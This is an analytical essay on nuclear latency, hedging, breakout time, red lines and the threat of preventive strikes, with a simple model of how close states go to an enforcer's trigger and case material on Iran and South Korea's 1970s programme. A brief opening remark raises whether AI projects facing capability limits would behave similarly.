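# Staying just below the line: how states adjust nuclear capability to the threat of preventive strikes, and whether AI projects would do the same

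## Nuclear latency, hedging and the means of enforcement

Nuclear latency is a state's capacity to build nuclear weapons, whatever its intentions. Many countries with a civil nuclear industry have some latency, and a few have enough to make a bomb soon after deciding to. Some of these few seem to have stopped there on purpose. Other governments punish states that try to build a bomb, with sanctions, sabotage and occasionally air strikes, so a state that stops just short of one may hope to keep the option and avoid punishment. How close it can safely come depends on who is watching and what would make them act. AI projects could face the same question if a government or some other body undertook to stop them from exceeding a certain level of capability.

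In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, described such a position on Iranian television. Asked whether Iran could produce a nuclear bomb, he replied that it had crossed every scientific and technological threshold, according to a transcript by MEMRI, a group that translates Middle Eastern media. He then gave the example of a car, which needs a chassis, an engine, a steering wheel and a gearbox. Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, he said, but "each one serves its own purpose". *Has Iran Become a De Facto Nuclear State?* (Cohen, 2024) interpreted this as a hint rather than a declaration. Semafor's *Iran's nuclear hints draw UN rebuke* reported that Western officials were worried. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, said without naming anyone that a very high Iranian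 official claimed to have everything in disassembled form. Fox News' *Iran's nuclear activities raise concerns as UN watchdog warns* quoted his reply to that claim, "please let me know what you have".

The comparison with car parts is a good description of how a nuclear programme looks from outside, because most parts of a bomb programme have other uses. Centrifuges also make reactor fuel, and missiles also carry ordinary explosives. An outsider can't tell from one of these parts alone whether a state means to build a bomb, just as a gearbox alone doesn't show whether its owner means to build a car.

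### The material and the weapon

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction of splitting atoms. The two main kinds are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Neither occurs in nature, so a state has to make them in specialised plants, and outsiders watch mainly these plants.

Natural uranium is almost entirely U-238, and only 0.7 percent of it is U-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of U-235, usually with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that drive the slightly heavier U-238 outwards. One centrifuge separates very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them into cascades. The same technology serves civilian and military purposes, and *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), a fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes the line between the two uses as hard to distinguish.

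Plutonium forms inside a reactor when U-238 absorbs neutrons. It stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it, so a state that wants plutonium for a bomb needs both a reactor and a reprocessing plant. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), judges reprocessing more demanding and more dangerous than enrichment, and harder to hide and protect. Iran has no reprocessing plant, so the argument about Iran is about uranium. With the reactors that Israel bombed in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, the concern was plutonium.

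How much a research reactor worries outsiders depends partly on its fuel. A reactor that runs on uranium enriched above 90 percent makes little plutonium, but its fresh fuel is already weapons-grade. Natural or low-enriched uranium is not weapons-grade, but a reactor that runs on it produces more plutonium. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation compares the two dangers to a see-saw, since reducing one increases the other.

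A state that has enough fissile material must still turn it into metal parts, design and build a device around them, and, if it wants to put the weapon on a missile, make it small and light. Policy writers call this weaponisation, and estimates of how long it would take differ considerably. At the time of the 2015 nuclear deal, American intelligence agencies estimated that it would take Iran one year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a State Department official repeated that figure in April 2022, but in March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told Congress it would take "several months" and did not explain his assumptions. Holdren puts the range of respectable estimates at a month to a year.

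The same Congressional Research Service paper cites IAEA reports indicating that Iran does not yet have a viable weapon design or a suitable detonation system. If that is right, Iran was missing some of the parts in Salehi's car analogy as well as the assembly.

### What the percentages mean

Enrichment levels are misleading. When Iran's highest level was a little under 20 percent, the Washington Institute, an American think tank on the Middle East, complained that this was closer to the 90 percent used in a bomb than it sounds.

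This is because enrichment works by removing U-238, and nearly all of the removal happens at low enrichment levels. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them U-235. To reach 5 percent, a plant has to remove 860 atoms of U-238, leaving 140 atoms in total. Going from 5 to 20 percent means removing only another 105. From 20 to 60 percent the number is about 23, and from 60 to 90 percent about 4. Real plants lose some U-235 in the waste, so the true quantities differ, but the pattern holds.

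Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units, which depend on the concentrations of U-235 in the feed, product and waste, not on the machine. These units can be used to calculate what share of the work for weapons-grade uranium a state has already done when it holds a stock at a lower enrichment level. Holdren gives this share for 5 and 60 percent, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives it for 20 percent. Goldston's *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026) uses the IAEA's account of Iran's stock. Its figure for 60 percent differs slightly from Holdren's because Goldston calculates the work needed to reach 90 percent, while Holdren uses the 93 percent that weapon designers are said to prefer. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* gives only a cautious lower bound.

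| Share of U-235 | Where it occurs | Work towards weapons grade already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent | Natural uranium | None |
| 3.67 percent | Power-reactor fuel; the ceiling in the 2015 deal with Iran | About 64 percent (Holdren's method; the figure is not his) |
| 5 percent | Upper end of ordinary power-reactor fuel | 71 percent (Holdren) |
| 20 percent | Some research reactors; "highly enriched" starts here | About 90 percent (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation) |
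| 60 percent | Iran's highest stockpiled level before June 2025 | 97 percent (Holdren); 99 percent (Goldston); over 90 percent (Iran Watch) |
| 90 percent | Weapons grade; some research and medical uses | All |

The row for 3.67 percent is the surprising one. A state that makes only ordinary reactor fuel, but enough of it, has done well over half the enrichment work needed for a bomb's worth of material. Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser call such a stock "stored enrichment work", a phrase that FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) borrows. A government that wants to keep another state far from the bomb therefore has to limit the stockpile as well as the centrifuges.

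Uranium enriched to 60 percent needs so little further enrichment to reach weapons grade that a modest number of centrifuges could finish the work. Iran Watch points out that this makes a secret site smaller and easier to hide. In WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026), nuclear security specialist Sébastien Philippe says that 60 percent material could already be used in a crude weapon, though not one light enough to go on a missile.

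Having 60 percent uranium does not put a state near the end of weaponisation. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist at the Middlebury Institute, told Scientific American after the war of 2026 began that there had been no evidence that Iran was close to a nuclear weapon. His remark is consistent with the table, which concerns the fuel. Much of the public quarrel over Iran has come from people who confuse progress on the fuel with progress on the bomb.

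### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Scholars roughly agree on what these terms mean but disagree about their exact boundaries. Those boundaries matter because governments have gone to war over whether a particular state had reached one.

*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a 2026 article in the *Texas National Security Review* about Iran's recent experience, treats latency as a spectrum that includes skills as well as technology. A country with a uranium mine and a small research reactor is near the bottom, and one with large enrichment or reprocessing plants, experts in the relevant explosives, and suitable missiles is near the top. Latency in this sense depends only on capability. Ariel Levite and Toby Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment use the word more narrowly. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (2026), they reserve it for capabilities that a state has built up without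 any plan for a weapons option, so a state stops being latent when it starts to hedge. The broad sense seems better because outsiders can observe capability far more easily than purpose, and the narrow sense requires them to judge a state's purpose before they can call it latent.

The standard account of nuclear hedging comes from Levite's 2002 article on states that had turned back from seeking nuclear weapons. He described hedging as a national strategy in which a state keeps, or at least appears to keep, a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons fairly quickly using its own technical capacity. This description also covers states that are bluffing about having the option. Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran later summarized hedging as "latency with intent".

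A state can hedge while expanding its nuclear capability or while reducing it. Iran arguably did the latter under the 2015 deal, when it accepted limits but kept its enrichment plants. Hedging often reflects disagreement at home about whether to build the bomb, and it lets a government put off the decision. It does not require a settled plan to stop short of a weapon. The political scientist Vipin Narang places "hard hedgers" at the far end of the range. These states try to have many pieces of a weapons programme ready. His signs of hard hedging include the ability to make weapons-grade material, theoretical work on weapons, work on delivery vehicles, and an open debate in the political mainstream about whether to seek the bomb.

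A threshold state has enough latency to make a weapon soon after deciding to. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* says that no agreed definition exists and uses the term as shorthand for Iran's position. Levite and Dalton define it more precisely, as a state that has what it needs to build a first nuclear device some three to six months after its leaders give the order. Such a state also intends to reach that position, has a programme and a plan for moving on quickly from there, and has some idea of how to use the position for political ends. They look for progress in five areas: fissile material, weaponisation, delivery vehicles, the military organisation to handle such weapons, and policy.

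Their definition also has an upper limit. A state that has made the fissile cores and the other components has arguably passed the threshold, even if it has never assembled them. India and Pakistan were in this position in the 1990s, colloquially described as a "screwdriver turn away" from the bomb.

Whether Japan and Iran count as threshold states depends on the definition. Japan has had the technology for separating plutonium since the 1970s, and Levite and Dalton estimate that it could probably develop weapons within months, but they find little public evidence of active plans. Japan would therefore be a threshold state under a test of capability alone, but not under their definition, which requires intent. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, called Iran in essence a threshold state because it enriched uranium to 60 percent, a test based only on the fuel. If the State Department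 was right in 2022 that weaponisation would take about a year, Iran at that time fell outside the three-to-six-month window, but General Milley's estimate of "several months" would have put it inside. Levite and Dalton's definition is therefore clearer than its rivals but not much easier to apply.

Watching for nuclear tests does not reliably show when a state has acquired weapons. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site, though it had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably did not start manufacturing weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s.

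### Breakout time

Governments rely on breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. They can put a number on it, whereas a state's purpose is hard to see and weaponisation nearly as hard. "Enough" usually means what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. For uranium, breakout time depends on the number and quality of the centrifuges and on the size and enrichment of the stock fed into them. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more for at least a decade.

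Breakout time does not include weaponisation. In March 2022 an American official put Iran's breakout time at as little as one week, and the following month another gave about a year for the remaining steps. Both could be right, since they were describing different stages. Breakout time also assumes that the state uses plants that inspectors already know about. The American government judged that Iran was more likely to use secret ones, a path that specialists call sneak-out and that would presumably take longer. The Congressional Research Service calls the one-year breakout figure an unclassified proxy for Iran's weapons capability, and a State Department official defended it as a helpful way to structure negotiations about enrichment. People have often used breakout time to forecast when a bomb would appear, but it is a poor measure for that purpose.

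### What the treaty permits and the inspectors check

The legal framework is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and states that have them agree to a process of disarmament. Article IV protects the peaceful use of nuclear energy without mentioning enrichment, but Iran and other members read it as covering enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* puts the word "right" in quotation marks and argues that any such right comes with a duty to accept inspections. It also notes that Iran's first enrichment work broke its safeguards obligations and was part of an organised weapons effort before 2003, which weakens Iran's case when it appeals to the letter of the treaty.

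The inspections are called safeguards. Under the standard agreement, a government declares its whole inventory of certain nuclear materials and the related facilities, and the IAEA checks that the declaration is correct and complete, looking for material missing from peaceful use and for undeclared material or activity. Its remit covers only fissile material and related work. No international body has a formal mandate to check for weapon design or delivery vehicles, so four of Levite and Dalton's five areas have no dedicated inspector.

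The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves room for hedging. It forbids states without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them but does not define the phrase, and it sets no limit on enrichment or stockpiles. A state may declare its centrifuges, admit inspectors and stockpile uranium enriched to a level with hardly any civilian use, all without violating the treaty's text. It may then withdraw on national security grounds with three months' notice and keep what it has built.

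Levite and Dalton argue that the negotiators understood this gap and accepted it, because many states would renounce the bomb only if they kept an option for extreme circumstances. The bargain rested on the assumptions that weapons-grade material would be hard to make and harder to hide, and that states without weapons would mostly refrain from accumulating it, or anything close to it, under a peaceful pretext. Iran strained the last assumption. According to Grossi, it was the only state without nuclear weapons that enriched uranium to 60 percent.

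The formal finding against Iran in June 2025 shows how little the law restricts the stockpile itself. The IAEA found that Iran had failed to give "technically credible" explanations for uranium particles that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. The treaty does not prohibit a declared stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, although Iran's stock did break the limits of the 2015 deal.

Levite and Dalton think a ban on threshold status is politically, legally and technically infeasible. They would instead have states near the threshold face heavier transparency obligations, and have suppliers of nuclear technology demand credible assurances that these states will go no further.

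### Enforcement outside the treaty

The IAEA can report a violation, and its board of member states can censure the offender, but it cannot force anyone to comply. Punishment comes from the UN Security Council or individual governments, which may also act against nuclear programmes that do not breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An enforcer here means anyone who can punish or stop a nuclear programme and may choose to do so. Enforcers can be allies as well as enemies. In the 1970s, the United States threatened to withdraw support from some of its own allies over their nuclear programmes.

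Sanctions cut a state off from trade, finance or nuclear supplies, but they work slowly and leave its nuclear facilities intact. Sabotage, such as planting faulty or malicious software, damages the facilities without open war. A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a state from gaining a future capability, rather than to stop an imminent attack. It is the most drastic of these means, and a hedging state's calculations depend mainly on the threat of one, because a strike can destroy decades of work in a night.

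A red line is a limit that an enforcer states, publicly or privately, and threatens to enforce. The trigger point is the level of capability at which it actually acts. The two may differ, because an enforcer can bluff, change its mind or keep its real limit secret. Neither has to match the legal limit, which is the manufacture of a weapon. Enforcers have reason to act well before that point, because a state with finished weapons is far more dangerous to attack. Iranian officials have long maintained that their programme was lawful, but Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

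An enforcer may also misjudge how far a programme has come. Levite and Dalton list several sources of error. Foreign experts tend to come from states with long experience of nuclear weapons and to judge by their own old habits of caution and reliability, which a state in a hurry may not share. They may also overrate the damage done by sabotage. Scientists inside a programme underestimate the work that remains, or promise too much to please their superiors, as Iraqi scientists appear to have done with Saddam Hussein. A hedging state therefore has to guess how much progress its enemies will think it has made and how much would make them attack, and its own leaders may not know exactly how far their programme has come.

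## How close to the line a state should go

A small model shows how guesses of this kind should affect the state's choice. Suppose a nuclear programme has a level, L, from 0 for no capability to 100 for a finished weapon, and is worth L points to the state. The enforcer has a trigger point, T. If L is at or below T, the enforcer leaves the programme alone and the state gets L points. If L is above T, the enforcer destroys the programme and the state ends up with minus C points, where C is the other harm it suffers, such as dead scientists or a humiliated government.

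No real programme has a single level, since a state can be far ahead on the fuel and far behind on the weapon, and nobody could measure the points in the model. The model is useful only for showing whether each assumption implies that a state should go closer to the line or stay further from it.

### Known and unknown triggers

If the state knows that T is 60, it should stop at 60. Stopping earlier gives up points without making the state safer, and going to 61 loses everything. The size of C makes no difference, because the state is never attacked. Every state that faces the same trigger makes the same choice, however much it fears an attack, so an outsider would see a cluster of states at 60 and none above it.

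Now suppose the state knows only that T lies somewhere from 20 to 100, with every point equally likely. The average is still 60. For any level in that range, the chance that the trigger lies below it is (L − 20)/80, and the state's average payoff is

L × (100 − L)/80 − C × (L − 20)/80

which is the worth of the programme times its chance of surviving, less the extra cost times the chance of a strike. To find the best level, consider what one more point does. It adds a point if the programme survives, and the chance of that is (100 − L)/80. It also has a 1 in 80 chance of being the step that brings on the strike, which costs the state L plus C. Going further therefore pays as long as 100 − L is greater than L + C. The best level is (100 − C)/2, or 20 if that comes out lower, since below 20 there is no risk to avoid.

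| Extra cost of a strike (C) | Best level | Chance of a strike | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 37.5 percent | 31.25 |
| 20 | 40 | 25 percent | 25 |
| 40 | 30 | 12.5 percent | 21.25 |
| 60 or more | 20 | None | 20 |

The distance between these levels and 60 is the state's safety margin. A state that aimed at the average trigger of 60 would face an even chance of a strike. It would do slightly worse than the best choice if C were 0 (30 points instead of 31.25) and much worse if C were 40 (10 instead of 21.25). Not knowing T also lowers the state's average score, since a state that could always find out T in advance would average 60 points.

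In the model, keeping the trigger secret lowers the programme's level from 60 to 50 even when C is 0, but the enforcer then has to attack three times in eight. An enforcer that dislikes war might reasonably prefer a programme at 60 and no attacks.

The best level also depends on how wide the range of uncertainty is. If T lies between 50 and 70, the average is again 60, but the best level is 50 for any value of C, because each further point risks a programme that is already worth 50. If all points are equally likely, no state gains by going above the bottom of the range when the top is at most twice the bottom. With a range of 50 to 70, states with very different fears of attack would therefore still cluster, but at 50. When the range runs from 20 to 100, they spread out between 20 and 50 according to C, and an outsider may see no cluster.

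### What clustering requires

States should cluster just below a limit if five conditions hold: they know the trigger, they can measure their own position, they can hold that position, they are safe while they stay below the limit, and the enforcer punishes states that cross it. The calculation that put every state at 60 assumed all five. The case with a wide range of possible triggers showed what happens when states don't know the trigger, and the other conditions can fail too.

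Suppose the state knows that T is 60 but may misjudge its own level by up to 40 points in either direction, with every error equally likely. Even if C is 0, it should aim at 40, below the 50 it would choose if it were unsure of the trigger instead. It should aim lower because the programmes that escape a strike are mostly smaller than their leaders believed, so the state also gets less from its successes. In practice the enforcer acts on its own estimate of the level, and the state has to allow for errors in that estimate as well.

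Standing still can be difficult because a stock of enriched uranium grows for as long as the centrifuges run, and engineers go on learning. If a programme at 50 gains 5 points a year by itself and the trigger is 60, the state has two years before it must start dismantling parts of the programme. Some programmes move in jumps, because a large plant either works or doesn't. If the next step would take a state from 45 to 70, it has to stop at 45, and outsiders may mistake the 15-point gap for caution.

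If a strike is equally likely at every level, the state should go as high as it can. With a 25 percent chance of attack and C at 40, a programme at 60 has an average payoff of 35, and one at 100 has an average payoff of 65. The case for going higher is stronger still if a finished weapon would deter the enforcer.

Finally, punishment must be likely enough to deter. If T is known to be 60 and C is 40, a state that crosses the line and goes all the way to 100 does better on average than one that stops, as long as the chance of punishment is below about 29 percent. A larger C lowers that figure, so a severe penalty can partly make up for uncertain enforcement.

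### Red lines and ways around them

The political scientists Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller have studied how governments choose red lines against nuclear programmes and how states exploit those choices. They identify four weaknesses: a line can be arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete.

An arbitrary line is hard to enforce because the points on either side of it hardly differ. An enforcer that has threatened war over enrichment beyond 20 percent will find it awkward to start one over 21 percent. The economist Thomas Schelling emphasized this problem in the 1960s. He observed that it is easier to agree on no poison gas than on some, because "some" raises the questions of how much and where.

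An imprecise line leaves room to argue about whether anyone has crossed it. Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. When American officials asked in November 1968 what that meant, the Israeli ambassador suggested that having an untested and unannounced weapon would not count as introducing one. American threats against Iran were also imprecise. Every president since George W. Bush had said that all options were on the table, but *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller 2021) pointed out that for most of that time Washington did not need to think concretely about what would trigger military action.

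An enforcer can't tell whether a state has crossed a line that can't be verified. A line that covers only some routes to a bomb also leaves the others open. For instance, if the enforcer concentrates on reactors and reprocessing plants, a state can still pursue a bomb by enriching uranium.

Every candidate for a nuclear red line seems to have at least one of these faults. A ban on testing is clear and easy to monitor, but a state can build a weapon without testing it. A ban on making a weapon covers what enforcers care about most, but the work happens indoors, where it is hard to detect. Even with hindsight, scholars disagree over whether Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan ever pursued weapons or only explored the idea. A cap on enrichment or on the stockpile is precise, and inspectors can check it at declared plants, but the number is arbitrary and a state can evade it with a secret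 plant. A ban on all enrichment and reprocessing is a clear line, but a centrifuge plant is easier to hide than a reactor.

Arbitrary lines encourage states to advance in small steps. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling compared the tactic to a child whose parents have told him not to go into the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and no single step seems worth making a scene over. Before long, his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

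The model can show why this works. Suppose the enforcer has drawn its line at 60, loses 1 point for each point by which the programme exceeds it, and would lose 20 points by going to war. It has no reason to attack at 61 or at 75, because its trigger point is 80. A state that expands its programme gradually may discover this when the enforcer protests but doesn't attack. Small steps therefore undermine the condition that the enforcer punishes those who cross the line, and they also help the state learn where the trigger point is. Altman and Powers (2022) note in *When Redlines Fail*, an essay on Russia and Ukraine, that an adversary can also simply ignore a red line.

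Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, objects to technical lines as such. He thinks that Western governments dealing with Iran repeated a habit from the Cold War, when the debate over arms control focused on the numbers of weapons and neglected what the Soviet Union wanted to do with them. If he is right that intentions matter more than tangible indicators, then an enforcer may also judge by intentions. The level of capability that triggers a strike would then change whenever the enforcer changed its mind about the state's leaders, and a state that had stayed at a capability of 50 for years could suddenly be over the line.

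Enforcers may also have different triggers. Hymans and Gratias compare Barack Obama's red line, which barred Iran from having a nuclear weapon, with that of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, which barred it from having the capability to make one. They trace the difference to Netanyahu's implicit assumption that enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb is as good as a bomb. A state facing both enforcers has to stay below the lower trigger. If two enforcers have separate triggers, each equally likely to lie anywhere from 20 to 100, the best level with C at 0 falls from 50 to about 33.

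### Volpe's sweet spot

The model assumes that a higher level of nuclear capability is always worth more. Tristan Volpe, a political scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, disputes this for states that use latency to bargain. During the Cold War, Italian officials threatened to keep an unrestricted civil nuclear programme in order to get more military help through NATO, and Japanese officials did the same to recover Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since 1945.

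Such a bargain requires the other side to believe both that the state will move towards the bomb if it is refused and that it will hold back if it gets what it wants. Latency makes the threat easier to believe but the promise harder to believe. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, calls this a credibility dilemma and looks for a "sweet spot" in which the target believes both. He places it at the ability to produce fissile material, by enrichment or reprocessing, and supports this with case studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea. Beyond that point the returns diminish because, as Volpe (2018) argues in *Threatening Proliferation*, each technical step makes a convincing promise harder to give and programmes become harder to turn around as they mature. In an interview for NPS Foundation's *Tristan Volpe, PhD*, he described leverage as an upside-down U, rising and then falling as latency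 increases.

This makes clusters hard to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that the threat is believable in proportion to L, that the promise is believable in proportion to 100 − L, and that leverage is the product of the two. Leverage then peaks at 50. A state that did not know the trigger, and faced no extra loss from a strike, also chose 50, because its payoff also rose and fell with L × (100 − L). An observer who found a programme at 50 could not tell from its level whether the state feared being bombed or thought that level gave it the most leverage.

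Volpe's argument also bears on two of the conditions for clustering. If programmes gather momentum, states near the weapon will find it hard to stop there. And if others stop believing a state's promises as its programme advances, staying just below the line may not be safe. But his evidence comes from a few countries that tried to extract concessions, so it is less informative about states that mainly want insurance against invasion. For them, a strong threat to build a weapon may be worth having even if nobody offers them concessions to give it up.

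### Deterrence without weapons

Schelling wrote that a threat to shoot at the next step deters only if it comes with the assurance "And if you stop I won't." Fuhrmann builds on this remark in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* to ask whether a state without a bomb can use its latency to deter an attack. In March 1977 the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč announced that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked, and that other countries could prevent this by keeping the peace. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small reprocessing plant at the time.

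Fuhrmann distinguishes three ways this might work. In deterrence by proliferation, the state threatens only to acquire the bomb. Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser did this in 1961 when he said Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to build a bomb during the war and then use it. Japan is the usual example, because American military intelligence estimated in 1999 that Japan could have a crude device within a year. China or North Korea would have to consider that in a long conflict.

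Deterrence by doubt depends on the attacker's fear that the state already has a bomb. Before the ground war of 1991, the American commander Norman Schwarzkopf worried that Iraq might use a nuclear device against his troops, but the ground war went ahead. Iraq had no such device, though it had begun a crash programme after invading Kuwait and hoped to have a weapon by April.

All three mechanisms face the same problems. The punishment comes late, so an attacker may win before it arrives, or may not look far enough ahead to notice the danger. Building a bomb, let alone using one, would also harm the state that threatens to do so. And trying to deter an attack may provoke it.

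Fuhrmann names three conditions that make success more likely but do not guarantee it. First, the state must have enrichment or reprocessing technology that its adversaries know about, since this shortens the delay and shows that the state is serious. Second, the stakes must be high, because nobody believes that a state would go nuclear over a minor quarrel. His example of a minor quarrel is the brief entry of Russian planes into Japanese airspace in 2006. Third, the state must show restraint by convincing others that it will not build a bomb unless someone attacks it. Restraint is essential only for deterrence by proliferation, since an enemy that expects the bomb anyway loses nothing by attacking, but it also makes a preventive strike less likely in general. Its drawback is that a state can't deter by doubt if others are convinced it has no bomb.

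Fuhrmann disagrees here with Volpe, who thinks that states struggle to use their programmes as leverage once they can both produce fissile material and turn it into a weapon, because others then see a bomb as inevitable. Fuhrmann argues that these states can still show peaceful intentions by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and complying with it, and by avoiding work on explosives and test sites. Both may be partly right, since these steps offer some reassurance, but an enemy that remembers the state's past conduct may discount them.

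Fuhrmann also thinks that strikes become less attractive as a programme grows. Its facilities spread out, some go underground, centrifuges can be moved, and its scientists know how to rebuild what the bombs destroy. An attack on a running reactor could also contaminate the surrounding country. In the model, a state far above the trigger might then be safer than one just beneath it, because the enforcer can no longer destroy the programme in one night. If so, the condition that the enforcer punishes states that cross the trigger holds only up to some level of capability, and a state might do best to get through the dangerous part quickly or in secret. How far this reasoning applies depends on the enforcer's air force. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Iran arguably met all three of Fuhrmann's conditions from 2023 to 2025, and its enemies attacked it anyway.

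### When the enforcer expects to lose its chance

An enforcer may strike a state that has stopped below the line because it does not trust the state to stay there. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the underlying problem. A rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would accept, since both would rather avoid a war. But both know the promise won't bind the rising state once it is dominant, so the declining state may fight while it still can.

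Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro noticed that this account takes a state's rise in power for granted. States usually have to decide to build up their power, and an enemy can respond to the decision. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) shows that peace prevails if the enemy can see the investment in power perfectly. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, an earlier summary on Monteiro's website, explains that the state knows investing would trigger a preventive war, so it does not invest.

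The result changes when the state can invest in secret. It may then be tempted to finish a bomb before anyone can stop it, and an enforcer that knows this may strike without conclusive evidence. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the enforcer would lose 100 points from a surprise bomb and 20 from a strike that prevented it. The enforcer gains by striking whenever it thinks the chance of a hidden programme is above 20 percent. If it strikes at 25 percent, then three times out of four it attacks a state that was not building a bomb. If it would lose only 5 points from a strike, a suspicion of just over 5 percent is enough.

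Debs and Monteiro thus question whether staying below the line is safe. The capabilities that would let a hedging state build a bomb also make it plausible that the state has a hidden programme. Openness should help, but inspectors have no mandate to look for weapon design work, so even a state with nothing to hide can't fully prove that it has no such programme.

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe reach a different view of the timing in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, the enforcer gets imperfect information about the programme over time and waits until a bomb seems imminent, so it tends to strike late. The outcome depends on when the programme happens to make progress and when the enforcer happens to find out. A bomb may arrive by surprise, or the enforcer may start a war over progress that never happened.

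In this model, the enforcer acts based on how close it currently believes the state is to a bomb. A hedging state can't observe that belief, so it doesn't know where the line is or how close it has come. Bas and Coe also conclude that better monitoring may encourage proliferation, presumably because an enforcer that trusts its monitoring waits longer before it acts. This is in some tension with Debs and Monteiro's finding that perfect transparency keeps the peace, but the two results are compatible because monitoring can improve a great deal and still be far from perfect.

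In a separate paper on nuclear deals, Bas and Coe argue that an enforcer and a state are most likely to agree early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when success seems near, and unlikely to agree in between. The enforcer threatens only sanctions to get an early deal, whereas to get a late one it threatens immediate conflict but also has to offer more. A state that expects the better offer will refuse the early one and continue its programme, even if it would be content never to have the bomb. States that stop because of a deal should therefore tend to stop either near the bottom of the range or close to the enforcer's trigger point.

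## Limits set by a protector: South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan, 1974–1990

An enforcer can punish a state that depends on it by cutting support instead of bombing. The United States could do this to South Korea and Taiwan, which in the 1970s relied on it for protection and for much of their nuclear industry, and to Pakistan, which in the 1980s relied on it for arms and money. Declassified American papers on South Korea and Pakistan show what limits Washington set, what it knew about breaches and why, for years, it preferred not to find Pakistan in breach.

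### South Korea's French plant

In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee objected, and came to doubt that the United States would stand by his country in a crisis. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017) cites Se Young Jang, who calls the withdrawal a major catalyst of Park's decision to seek nuclear weapons.

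According to Han (2020), in *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*, the secret plan had two stages. South Korea would first buy heavy-water power reactors and a research reactor from Canada, because these make weapons-grade plutonium more easily than the common light-water type. It would then buy plutonium-extraction technology from the French company Saint-Gobain. The Korea Times (2008) described a letter to Seoul in which a South Korean ambassador estimated that the Canadian reactors could yield three to six weapons a year, but not under international controls.

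In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior South Korean defence planners wanted to be able to produce nuclear weapons eventually. By November Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's staff had firmer evidence. President Park had told Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977, and his government was negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant. American intelligence analysts thought South Korea could have a weapon by 1980 if it violated its safeguards. In January 1975 an interagency study concluded that it could have both weapons and missiles within ten years.

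The United States gained leverage over South Korea before demanding anything of it. Canada required South Korea to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a condition of its reactor sale, and Seoul ratified the treaty in April 1975. Seoul also accepted a US veto over reprocessing fuel from American-supplied reactors. France did not object. One French diplomat said that there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales, and that France would accept a cancellation if Saint-Gobain recovered its costs.

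*Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memorandum to Kissinger from Lodal and Elliott of the National Security Council staff, outlined the embassy's next message to Seoul. The embassy would warn that the reprocessing plant could jeopardize an American loan for the Kori II power reactor, ask Seoul not to proceed, and offer support for a shared regional plant instead. Lodal and Elliott doubted that this would end the matter, writing that even without the French deal, "the basic incentives for ROK [Republic of Korea] nuclear weapons development will remain."

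Ambassador Richard Sneider asked South Korea to cancel the reprocessing plant in August 1975, and it refused twice that autumn. Its officials called the plant a training facility and asked why Washington objected to it when Japan was buying a much larger one from the same country. Sneider answered that Japan was not on the DMZ, the strip that divides the two Koreas. When a visiting South Korean official promised international safeguards and access for American inspectors, Myron Kratzer of the State Department replied that the basic worry was the physical presence of a plutonium plant in South Korea. The American limit was therefore much lower than that of the treaty, which allowed a small, inspected reprocessing plant.

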